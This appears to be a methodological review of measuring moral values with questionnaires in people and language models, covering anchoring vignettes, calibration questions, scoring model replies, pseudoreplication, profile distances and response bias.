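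$$\mathrm{CFI}=1-\frac{df}{df_0}\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSEA}}{\mathrm{RMSEA}_0}\right)^2,$$

where the subscript 0 marks the baseline and $df$ stands for degrees of freedom (395 for the five-foundation model of 30 items and 435 for the baseline). Suppose the model's RMSEA is a good 0.05. If the baseline's RMSEA is 0.20, the CFI is 0.94. If the items are only weakly correlated and the baseline's RMSEA is 0.12, the CFI is 0.84, although the model's RMSEA has not changed. Baseline values for the questionnaire are typically low, so a poor CFI alone should not count heavily against it.

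The case against the five-foundation model, however, rests on more than the CFI. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) tested earlier models on 2,271 people and found that none fitted adequately. They proposed a model with seven foundations and a general factor that may reflect acquiescence, and replicated it in further samples.

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, the MFQ-2's developers used a looser method called alignment to compare 19 populations. Alignment estimates group means that leave as few large differences in loadings and intercepts as possible, instead of requiring these to be equal across groups. The developers concluded that the questionnaire works well across cultures, but alignment can't detect a shift common to all of a foundation's items either.

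### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues address this by having everyone rate the same invented people. In their example, respondents first rate how much say they themselves have in government, from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say"). They then rate the people in five short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, in random order. All five people lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to address the problem and seems likely to win. Moses can't vote, thinks that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. Since every respondent reads the same description of Moses, differences in how they rate his say should come from where they place the categories.

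The simplest correction replaces each person's self-rating with its position among that person's own vignette ratings. With two vignettes, a self-rating becomes 1 if it is below the lower vignette rating, 2 if it equals that rating, 3 if it is between the two, 4 if it equals the higher one, and 5 if it is above both.

| | Self-rating | Lower vignette | Higher vignette | Recoded self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
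| First respondent | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Second respondent | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The first respondent has the higher self-rating, but the second ranks higher after recoding because the first rates themselves below the higher vignette and the second rates themselves above it. That vignette describes the same level for both respondents.

This method compares only answers from the same person, so renumbering the categories can't change the result and the steps between them don't need to be equal. The recoded scores are still ordinal, and they lose information when ratings tie. For example, someone who gives both vignettes and themselves a 3 could belong in position 2, 3 or 4. King and colleagues therefore also offer a statistical model that estimates how thresholds vary with characteristics such as age and education.

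One study tried anchoring vignettes on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election, yet they rated their own say in government lower than the Chinese respondents did. Recoding the answers relative to the vignettes reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, describes a check against an eye chart. Slovaks did better on the chart than Chinese respondents but rated their own eyesight as worse, and adjusting the ratings with vignettes restored the chart's order.

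### The two assumptions and the evidence from health surveys

The method assumes that people use the same thresholds for themselves as for the vignettes (response consistency). This fails if, for example, people who feel inferior set a higher threshold for "a lot of say" when rating themselves. The method also assumes that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level, apart from random error (vignette equivalence).

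The method can help even if the assumptions are only roughly true. Suppose a person's self-rating is their true level $A$ plus a shift $d_s$, and their vignette ratings reveal a shift $d_v$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$(A+d_s)-d_v=A+(d_s-d_v).$$

If $d_s$ is 0.5 and $d_v$ is 0.3, the correction reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.2. If $d_v$ is −0.2, it increases the error to 0.7.

Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. About 9,400 people rated vignettes on mobility, and about 8,800 rated vignettes on memory and learning. They tested vignette equivalence by checking whether the perceived distances between vignettes depended on age, sex or education. They tested response consistency by comparing the thresholds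 people used for the vignettes with those implied by their self-ratings and objective measures, such as walking speed, grip strength and word recall.

Both assumptions failed between countries. Within countries, vignette equivalence held in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India but not in Tanzania or the other Asian countries. Hirve and colleagues concluded that vignettes could not correct the comparison between countries. But with samples this large, a test can reject an assumption because of departures too small to matter, and a rejection does not show that the uncorrected ratings are any better. The evidence on response consistency is thinner, coming from only 293 people for mobility and 373 for cognition at three sites.

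On a topic closer to values, He and colleagues used vignettes to rescale 296,415 PISA students' ratings of their teachers in 64 cultures. The rescaled ratings tended to be more comparable and to correlate more positively with mathematics scores. Country rankings changed substantially, and Asian cultures moved to the top for teacher support. But students from poorer families and those with weaker mathematics scores more often put the vignettes in the wrong order, so the correction is less reliable for them. The vignettes also used frequent homework and returning answers before exams as signs of support, which students in different cultures may not agree show a teacher's concern.

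This last problem would probably be worse for moral questionnaires. A vignette about loyalty might describe a woman who refuses to report her brother's theft and ask how much she values loyalty. Some respondents would see strong loyalty to family, while others would see disloyalty to the community. Their ratings would differ because of their moral views, and subtracting that difference would remove part of what the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

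### Calibration questions

Benjamin and colleagues extend the idea to any question whose true answer should be the same for everyone, which they call a calibration question. Some of these are vignettes, and others are visual questions about how dark a circle is, how curvy a line is or how large a region on a map is. Visual questions leave less room for interpretation than vignettes, whose readers may fill in missing details from their own lives.

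Their model describes each person's use of the scale by a "shifter" $a$ and a "stretcher" $b$:

$$\text{person's rating}=a+b\times\text{average respondent's rating}.$$

Suppose the average respondent rates three circles 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and one person rates them 45, 55 and 65. For this person, $b$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 30. If they rate their life satisfaction 70, the equivalent on the average respondent's scale is (70 − 30) / 0.5 = 80. Estimates for individuals are noisy and biased when there are only a few calibration questions, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages, variances and correlations for whole samples instead.

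In one survey, 3,358 people in the United States answered 18 calibration questions and 33 questions about well-being. Those who gave higher ratings on the calibration questions about circles, lines and maps also tended to rate their own lives higher, but the correlation was only 0.12. The correlation between vignette ratings and people's ratings of their own lives was 0.39. It could be stronger because vignettes capture more of the relevant differences in how people use the scale, or because people project their own situation onto the vignettes.

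Removing random error and differences in scale use reduced the variance of well-being by more than half. Correlations with age, income and other characteristics changed less consistently. Those for life satisfaction barely changed, while several for anxiety changed more. Demographic groups used the scale similarly near 70, the average for life satisfaction, but differently near 55. A correction that works for a widely endorsed value such as care may therefore be wrong for purity, whose ratings are closer to the middle of the scale.

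Visual questions are limited in moral surveys because the way someone rates a grey circle can't show what they would count as "extremely relevant" to right and wrong. The questions might also change the answers they are meant to correct. In Schoonees and colleagues' experiment, judging coloured cylinders changed how people rated the statements that followed. Benjamin and colleagues randomized whether the calibration questions came before or after the well-being questions.

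### Plant's argument that scales are comparable on average

In *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2024) argues that these worries are often exaggerated. He assumes that respondents want the researcher to understand them. They can't agree with each other on what a 7 means, so they look for the interpretation that others are most likely to choose, much as strangers who had to meet in New York without communicating might go to Grand Central Station at noon. Plant argues that the natural choice is to space the numbers evenly and let the ends stand for the realistic limits of the feeling. People will differ somewhat about where those limits are, but random differences cancel out in a large sample, so only a bias shared by a whole group distorts its average.

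Plant accepts that such biases may exist but argues that they are small. In one study, correcting for them with vignettes reversed the order of men and women in life satisfaction, but only because the two were almost equal. Women averaged 2.95 and men 2.93 before the correction, which lowered the women's average to 2.91. In another study, the correction changed European countries' averages by about 0.2 on a five-point scale. That moved Denmark from first to third, but it is far too little to explain the gap between Finland, at 7.8 out of 10, and Afghanistan, at 2.4. Plant also doubts the vignettes themselves, since Germans who read about the same widower disagreed about whether he was satisfied with his life.

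*A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (Plant, 2020), an earlier version of the argument, adds evidence from migration. Immigrants to Canada from more than 100 countries reported about the same life satisfaction as other Canadians, whatever their country of origin. If they kept their old scales when they moved, this result suggests that people around the world use similar scales. But as Plant acknowledges, the inference fails if they changed their scales on arrival, and the reference-group effect would lead them to do so.

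The argument is less convincing for moral ratings. Plant expects people everywhere to have similar ideas of the best and worst feelings because they share a biology and experience similar joys and losses. Plant grants that this doesn't hold for height or health, which people judge relative to their compatriots or their age group. Moral concern could easily be more like health, because what counts as an exceptional degree of loyalty or purity depends on what a community normally expects.

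Differences in moral ratings can also be much smaller than the gap between Finland and Afghanistan. The 1.4-point difference in purity between Norwegians and moderate Americans is spread over six items, or 0.23 points per item on a six-category scale. That is about the size of the adjustment for European countries that Plant considers too small to matter.

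## How a language model's value profile is computed and compared

Researchers who give moral questionnaires to language models score the answers with rules written for people. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave the MFQ-30 to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM in an early example, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023). They asked each model every question 50 times, kept the most common answer to each, scored each foundation, and looked for the human group with the closest scores.

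Later studies follow much the same steps. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) uses the MFQ-30, with and without asking models to play a character. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses two versions of the PVQ. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) uses the MFQ-2 in eight languages.

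| Study | Questionnaire | Models | Repetition of each item | How a reply becomes a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | MFQ-30 | 15 | 10 runs | First digit of the reply |
| Song and colleagues | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | 8 | Both orders of the answer scale | Rating from 1 to 6 |
| Marraffini and colleagues | Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | 15 | 6 instructions × 10 runs | A second model extracts the rating |
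| Andersen and Dichas | Norwegian MFQ-30 | 6 | Both orders of the answer scale | Average of the digits 1 to 6, weighted by probability |
| Aksoy | MFQ-2 | 4 | 100 runs per language | Verbal label converted to 1 to 5 |

### From a question to a number

Costa and colleagues send each item in a separate prompt, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. They list the six labeled answers and ask for a reply that starts with an integer from 0 to 5. This assumes that the model has a position on the scale and that one of the digits expresses it. A person who finds a question meaningless can leave it blank, but prompts often discourage models from doing so. Aksoy told models not to apologize or add a disclaimer, and never to use words such as "cannot" and "unable".

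When a survey requires a model to choose a rating, the model's description of itself can be scored as a value. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the PVQ-40 to Gemini, ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek. DeepSeek rated portraits of ambitious or powerful people especially low, and its replies explained that an AI has no personal ambitions. In its reply to one such portrait, Gemini also denied any personal desire to impress people, but it noted that its developers evaluate its performance, and it chose "a little like me". The two models described their situation similarly, but their different ratings appear in their profiles as a difference in values.

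Some models refuse to answer. Costa and colleagues repeated failed attempts, and if a model playing a character still gave no rating for a question, they dropped that character from the model's results. Marraffini and colleagues let models reason before answering, then had GPT-3.5 extract the rating and return 0 for a refusal. The scale starts at 1, so a 0 shouldn't be averaged as a rating. If it were, a model that refused one time in ten and otherwise answered 4 would average 3.6 instead of 4.0. Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have rated the refused statements like the others, which is doubtful if it refuses mainly the statements it would reject most strongly.

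### Repeated runs and token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, part of a word or digit) and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one. At higher temperatures, its answers can vary, so researchers can ask the same question many times and average the answers. They can also read the probabilities of the digits directly.

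Costa and colleagues do both. If $z_n$ is the model's raw score for the digit $n$, the probability of that digit at temperature $T$ and the expected rating are

$$p_n(T)=\frac{e^{z_n/T}}{\sum_{m=0}^{5}e^{z_m/T}},\qquad \mu(T)=\sum_{n=0}^{5}n\,p_n(T).$$

The second formula treats the digits as interval data even when scoring a single item. A model evenly split between 3 and 5 gets the same 4.0 as a model that always answers 4.

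The expected rating also depends on the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 one model answers 4 with a probability of 60% and 5 with a probability of 40%, while another has these probabilities reversed. Their expected ratings are 4.40 and 4.60. At 0.5, the temperature Marraffini and colleagues used, they are 4.31 and 4.69. At 0.1, which Costa and colleagues used, each model gives its most likely answer about 98% of the time, and the expected ratings are 4.02 and 4.98. Keeping only the most common answer, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, gives 4 and 5. The difference between the same two models therefore ranges from 0.2 to 1 point on the scale.

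In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). For some models, Kirgis multiplied each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and added the results. The published formula doesn't rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, so any probability on other tokens counts as a rating of 0. If a model gives 2 a probability of 10%, 3 50% and 4 30%, the formula gives 2.9, whereas rescaling gives 3.2. For the other models, Kirgis averaged the ratings from ten runs, which avoids this problem.

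Andersen and Dichas rescale the probabilities of the six digits, so they avoid it too. But they had to end each prompt with "Svar:" (Norwegian for "Answer:"), because otherwise one model almost always gave the digit 1 the highest probability. They tried four such endings on two models. The order of the foundations stayed broadly the same, but the totals changed, so the totals depend partly on the prompt.

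### Averaging over instructions, items and values

The Greatest Good Benchmark, which Marraffini and colleagues built from the Oxford scale, averages a model's answers over six versions of the instructions. Two versions list the answers in words, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or the reverse. The other four add numbers from 1 to 7, and two of those four use 7 for "strongly disagree". The researchers convert all answers to the same direction before averaging, so a tendency to pick high numbers should cancel out.

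Averaging answers over the usual and reversed numbering fully cancels a model's preference for higher digits only if the preference shifts the answers by equally many categories in both directions. Suppose a model would answer 6 on a 7-point scale without this preference, and the preference adds two to whatever digit it picks. With the usual numbering, the digit can only rise to 7, the top of the scale. With reversed numbering, the digit 2 becomes 4, which is also 4 on the original scale. The average is 5.5 instead of 6. A model that ignores the labels and always picks the digit 6 averages 4 across the two numberings, which looks like a neutral opinion.

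Marraffini and colleagues drop results with a high variance to avoid such uninformative averages. The five averages they dropped, out of 30, had standard deviations from 2.28 to 2.76, and the rest had standard deviations of at most 1.85. But these standard deviations combine differences between runs, instructions and statements. A model that always strongly agreed with two of the harm statements and always strongly disagreed with the other two would have a standard deviation of 3 and be rejected as inconsistent, even though it gave each statement the same rating every time.

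The next step is to average the items for each value. Some researchers also centre the results, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, lists an earlier benchmark that does so. Costa and colleagues leave the averages as they are. The table shows some of their results for models not playing a character.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 2.55 |
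| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Average of 15 models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |

On the same scale, politically moderate Americans average about 3.4 on care and 2.1 on purity.

Costa and colleagues draw these profiles as radar charts, with one spoke for each foundation and a polygon joining the scores. Readers tend to compare lengths along the spokes, which assumes that a point on care is worth as much as a point on purity. They may also compare the areas of the polygons, but these depend on where the numbering starts. If two models score 1 and 2 on every foundation, the areas of their polygons differ by a factor of 4. If the answers were numbered from 1 to 6, as in the Norwegian version, instead of 0 to 5, the scores would be 2 and 3 and the factor would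 be 2.25.

The shaded bands on the charts are also hard to interpret. Costa and colleagues describe them as standard errors across repeated runs, but GPT-4.1's band on care seems to reflect differences between the six care items. Its standard error is 0.57, while the model's answers to the same question had an average standard deviation of only 0.07 when it played characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has standard errors of 0 on care, 1.00 on fairness and 0.50 on purity. Two usable items per foundation would produce these figures if the answers were 2 and 4 on fairness and 2 and 3 on purity. If refusals left only two items per foundation, the chart compares this model with the others on different questions.

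### Why repeated runs are not respondents

In a survey of people, the standard error shows how much the average would vary if different people had taken part. Repeated runs sample one model's answers to one prompt, so more runs give a more precise estimate of the model's average for that prompt but no information about other prompts or models.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that separate runs can be independent draws from a model's possible outputs, but warns that treating them as independent participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. This mistake is usually called pseudoreplication. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), researchers who compare models by averaging 20 runs of each have one data point per model.

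At low temperatures, extra runs may add almost no information. Costa and colleagues measure a model's "moral robustness" as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of its ten answers to a question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores about 108, so its average standard deviation is 0.009. That would result if all ten answers were identical for 97% of the combinations of character and question, and one answer differed by one category in each of the rest. Grok 4 scores 3.3, which corresponds to about one such differing answer in nearly every set of ten. This measure approaches infinity for every model as the temperature approaches 0, so it describes a model at a particular temperature.

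Whether a result is significant can depend on what is counted as an independent observation. At temperature 0, GPT-4 averaged 3.77 on impartial beneficence in the Greatest Good Benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.82. Marraffini and colleagues mark this as significantly different from the human average of 3.65. Treating all 300 answers as independent gives a *t* value of 2.5, which is significant at the 5% level. But at temperature 0 the ten runs of each prompt should be almost identical, and there are only 30 prompts (five statements in six versions). Treating each prompt as one observation gives a *t* value of 0.8, which is far from significant. Even 30 overstates the number of independent observations, because the six versions of a statement are not independent of each other.

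In Aksoy's study, an analysis of variance of the care scores gave an *F* value of 3,264 for differences between the four models. With the same averages and spreads, *F* grows in proportion to the number of runs, so ten runs per language would have given about 326 and a thousand about 32,600. Aksoy also compared Western with non-Western languages. GPT-3.5's equality scores averaged 2.66 and 2.74, a difference of less than a tenth of a category, with a *p* value of 0.012. The test's sample size was 400 completed questionnaires per group, but the conclusion is about languages, and each group had only four.

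The opposite problem arises when a model always gives the same answer. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) asked six models to answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 cultures, and called the 50 runs for each combination of model and culture "synthetic populations". For Llama 3.3 70B, the analysis of variance returned no result on several items because the answers didn't vary enough. Fifty people would rarely all give the same answer, but 50 runs may do so only because one digit was much more likely than the others.

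The same confusion affects effect sizes. Take a model that answers 4 in 98% of runs and 5 in the rest, and another that does the reverse. Their averages are 4.02 and 4.98, and the standard deviation of each model's runs is 0.14. The difference is

$$\frac{4.98-4.02}{0.14}\approx 6.9$$

standard deviations, which would be extraordinary for two groups of people. If people's answers to the item have a standard deviation of 0.8, however, the difference is 0.96 / 0.8 = 1.2 standard deviations. The larger number shows that the models' answers are easy to tell apart. The smaller one compares their difference with the differences between people, which is usually what readers want to know. Both still treat the step from 4 to 5 as one unit.

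Marraffini and colleagues divide the difference between the model's average and the human average by the standard deviation of the model's own answers. On instrumental harm, GPT-4 averaged 2.04 and Claude 3 Haiku 2.12, compared with 3.31 for people. GPT-4 is further from the human average, but its effect size is smaller (−0.73 against −0.88) because its answers varied more. Dividing by the human standard deviation of 1.22 instead gives −1.04 for GPT-4 and −0.98 for Claude 3 Haiku, so GPT-4 then has the larger effect size.

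### Distances between profiles

Many studies treat each profile as a point in a space with one dimension per value and compare two profiles by the distance between them. Abdulhai and colleagues added up the absolute differences between a model's five foundation scores and those of nine human groups. PaLM was nearest to conservative Koreans, at 0.900, followed closely by moderate Koreans, at 0.933. The GPT-3 version DaVinci3 was 1.817 from moderate Koreans and 1.833 from liberal ones. Moving one answer by one category changes a foundation's average by 0.17, so a single answer could decide which group is nearest.

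Unequal steps between answers can also change which group is nearest to the model. Suppose a questionnaire has one item each for care, loyalty and purity. A model answers 5, 3 and 3. Everyone in group P answers 4, 3 and 3, and everyone in group Q answers 5, 2 and 2. The table shows the straight-line distance from the model to each group, which is the square root of the summed squared differences.

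| Numbers for the five answers | Model to group P | Model to group Q | Nearer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.41 | P |
| 1, 2.2, 3, 3.8, 5 | 1.20 | 1.13 | Q |

The second numbering makes the outer steps one and a half times as wide as the inner ones. Its non-linearity cost is about 0.12, within the range that Kaiser and Lepinteur consider plausible. Summing absolute differences is slightly more stable here, since P stays nearer under both numberings. But Q becomes nearer once the step from 4 to 5 is more than twice as wide as the step from 2 to 3, which is possible with a non-linearity cost of just over 0.13.

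A distance also needs an exchange rate between values, because it has to weigh a gap on care against a gap on purity. Andersen and Dichas take theirs from the Norwegian respondents. They use the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$d^2=(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's profile, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average human profile and $\Sigma$ describes how people's scores vary and correlate. A gap counts for less if people often differ in the same way. Changing the unit or the zero point of a foundation's scores has no effect on $d^2$, but making the steps between answers unequal does.

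Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, had a $d^2$ of 3.65, and Qwen3-14B, from Alibaba, had 6.26. Whether these distances are large depends on what the model represents. The average $d^2$ of individual Norwegians from their own mean is 5, because this average always equals the number of dimensions (apart from a tiny correction for sample size). Gemma 4 is therefore closer to the mean than Norwegians are on average, if the model is treated as a single respondent. But it is very far off as an estimate of the population's mean, since the means of two random samples of this size would typically have a $d^2$ of about 0.01. Andersen and Dichas state that a model's profile is one point and not a population, which favours treating it as a single respondent.

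Both figures come from averaging two profiles, one with the answer scale in the usual order and one with it reversed. Gemma 4's two profiles had squared distances ($d^2$) of 5.42 and 2.80 from the Norwegian mean, which average 4.11, but the averaged profile is at 3.65, because the midpoint of two different profiles always has a smaller squared distance from the mean than the two have on average. The difference between 4.11 and 3.65 implies a $d^2$ of about 1.8 between the two profiles, so reversing the scale moved the model about half as far, in squared distance, as its averaged profile is from the Norwegian mean.

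A small distance doesn't show that a model shares human values, or even that its answers depend on the questions. A respondent who answered 4 to every item would score 24 on all five foundations and, given the published means, standard deviations and correlations, would have a $d^2$ of about 2.0. Andersen and Dichas found that asking Gemma 4 to answer as an adult Norwegian reduced its distance from 3.65 to 2.05, which is no better than answering 4 throughout. They therefore exclude models that fail the questionnaire's two check items. Three of the six models failed, and their profiles were close to the human mean on every foundation.

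Averages of many people also tend to lie away from the ends of the scale. Kirgis plots the models and the human average along the two directions in which the profiles vary most, and finds that larger and more capable models from almost every company are further from the human average. Part of this distance could come from a real change in values, since the newer models rate disloyalty and disobedience as less serious. But models that consistently choose the same clear answer will also move away from a human average, even if many individuals would choose that answer too. For descriptions of people merely breaking a social norm, most companies' models averaged about 0, below the human average.

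Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, try to do justice to this variation by representing each model as a cloud of answers instead of a point. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the results in a ten-dimensional space of Schwartz's values, together with about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. Their distance between a model $A$ and a country $B$ is

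$$W_2^2=\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_A-\boldsymbol{\mu}_B\rVert^2+\text{a term for the difference in spread}.$$

The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were farther than that from their closest country. Differences between averages made up about 92% of the squared distance. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less than the least varied country. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a narrow set of values outside the range of human diversity.

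A country's spread comes from differences between people, while a model's comes from differences between its answers to many queries. One person who answered 150,000 queries would probably also vary less than a whole country. Measuring the distance between averages avoids this problem, but the result still depends on how the answers are numbered. Country averages also cancel out most of the differences between individuals, so a model can be further from every country than the countries are from each other and still resemble many people.

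Researchers can also use distances between profiles to choose which people to include in a study. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) starts with 959 Americans who completed a 57-item PVQ. It centres each person's ratings on their own average and represents them as a point in 19 dimensions, then selects 152 profiles that are as far apart as possible. Centring does not remove a tendency to choose the ends of the scale, so the selection may favour people who respond that way as well as people with unusual values.

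Song and colleagues avoid distances by comparing the order of the ten values. The rank correlation between a model's PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 profiles averaged 0.74 across the eight models. They then built a third profile from everyday questions, using the probability that the model would generate replies associated with each value. Its rank correlations with the two questionnaire profiles averaged 0.31 and 0.28, respectively. The order of the averages can still depend on the numbers assigned to the response options, as it can for groups of people. The low correlations also depend on how the replies are scored, though the gap remained significant when they corrected for reply length.

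Some comparisons of distance hold under any numbering that keeps the answers in order. The model in the example, at 5, 3 and 3, is always nearer to group P, at 4, 3 and 3, than to a group at 3, 2 and 3, because on every item P's answer either equals the model's or lies between the model's and the other group's. This result holds for straight-line distances and sums of absolute differences, but not always for the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations. When people within a group give different answers, this check too requires the number of people who gave each answer.

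## Response bias in language models' questionnaire answers

Two language models can have different value profiles because they judge the statements differently, or because one tends to choose higher numbers regardless of the statement. In surveys of people, researchers use reverse-keyed items to separate these explanations. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did the same with 56 models and concluded that most of the variation between them came from how they used the scale.

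The main test was the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits that 20,993 people had already completed. For each trait, 40% to 60% of the items are reverse-keyed, such as "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. The models answered as themselves, with each item in a new conversation and the temperature set to 0.

### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

Meyer and colleagues write respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

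$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the strength of the trait and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The key $k_j$ is 1 for an ordinary (forward-keyed) item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias $b_i$ is a lean towards one end of the scale, and it moves every answer in the same direction.

A respondent's average answer is therefore about $\theta_i+b_i$ on the forward-keyed items and $2m-\theta_i+b_i$ on the reverse-keyed ones. If these two averages are $\bar R_f$ and $\bar R_r$, the estimates have the same form as for a single pair of opposing statements:

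$$\hat\theta_i=m+\frac{\bar R_f-\bar R_r}{2},\qquad \hat b_i=\frac{\bar R_f+\bar R_r}{2}-m.$$

The same reasoning shows what makes respondents differ from each other. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on forward-keyed items have low averages on reverse-keyed ones, and the correlation $\rho$ between the two averages is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, the same respondents are high on both, and $\rho$ is positive. When trait and bias are unrelated and each average covers enough items to cancel out random error, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is

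$$\pi_b=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

### Variation between models

The correlations had opposite signs for people and models on all five traits.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |
| 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |

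For neuroticism, the formula gives a bias share of 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, the share ranges from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models.

These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's answers is due to bias. If all models had nearly the same personality, even a small bias would account for most of the variation between them. But the models' trait scores were close to the midpoint of the scale, so there was little sign of a strong shared personality.

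The result also depends on which models took part. Of the 56, 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Five models gave the same number to every item. Without those five, the correlations fall to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still implies bias shares of 78% to 87%. The proprietary models' correlations were positive but weaker. Their typical bias matched the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Among leading models alone, the bias share would probably be lower than 81%.

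Some models tended to choose high numbers and others low ones, so a general tendency to agree with the user does not explain the pattern. Social desirability bias does not explain it either, because it would appear in the trait scores as higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open.

### Why consistency is highest without reverse-keyed items

Researchers often defend a model's profile by showing that the model answers related items consistently. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them. Values above about 0.8 normally count as good.

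Bias can produce a high alpha on its own. After researchers reverse the scores of the reverse-keyed items, bias raises a respondent's scores on the forward-keyed items and lowers them on the others. Two items with the same key therefore move together because of bias, while two items with opposite keys move apart. On a long questionnaire where a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the average correlation between items is about

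$$\bar r\approx\frac{\sigma_\theta^2+(1-2p)^2\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

Response bias has its full effect when no items are reverse-keyed and cancels out when half are. The table gives exact values for a ten-item scale and two sets of respondents. In the first set, the variances of trait, bias and error are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, so bias is the largest component, as it was among the models. In the second, they are 0.30, 0.04 and 0.66, which is closer to the human pattern.

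| Reverse-keyed items | Mostly bias: average correlation | Mostly bias: alpha | Mostly trait: average correlation | Mostly trait: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

With no reverse-keyed items, respondents who differ mostly in bias look more consistent than those who differ mostly in the trait. Alpha can even be negative on a balanced scale, because ten items, five keyed in each direction, form 25 pairs with opposite keys and only 20 with the same key. Alpha is negative in this example if the trait variance is less than a ninth of the bias variance.

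Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 measures: the five personality traits and 24 measures of risk-taking. The risk measures included choices between gambles, where "reverse-keyed" means that the risky option has the other label. The share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items among models, but at only −0.41 among people. For models, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on measures where nearly all items had the same key. On balanced measures, the items were almost unrelated and alpha fell as low as −0.52.

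The pattern appeared under all ten ways of putting the questions to the open-weight models, including with the answer options in reverse order. Reversing the options for every item doesn't help, because a model that favours one end of the scale will still favour it on every item. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the options for only half the items, which nobody had yet tested. This could cancel a preference for a number or a position, but not a preference for the word "agree".

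### What carries over to moral questionnaires

The MFQ-30, the MFQ-2 and the PVQ have no reverse-keyed items, so researchers cannot run this test on models' published moral profiles. Meyer and colleagues studied only personality and risk, and they leave open whether their results hold elsewhere. The bias was larger on the risk measures than on the personality questionnaire, perhaps because models' training data contain more about personality tests. The bias on moral questionnaires could be within this range or outside it.

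If moral ratings behaved like answers to the personality questionnaire, most of a typical difference between two models' scores would be bias. A score from forward-keyed items alone is $\theta+b$, the trait plus the response bias. With bias shares of 81% to 90%, a one-point difference between two models' scores would reflect, on average, a trait difference of only 0.10 to 0.19 points. For two people, the figure would be 0.84 to 0.91 points.

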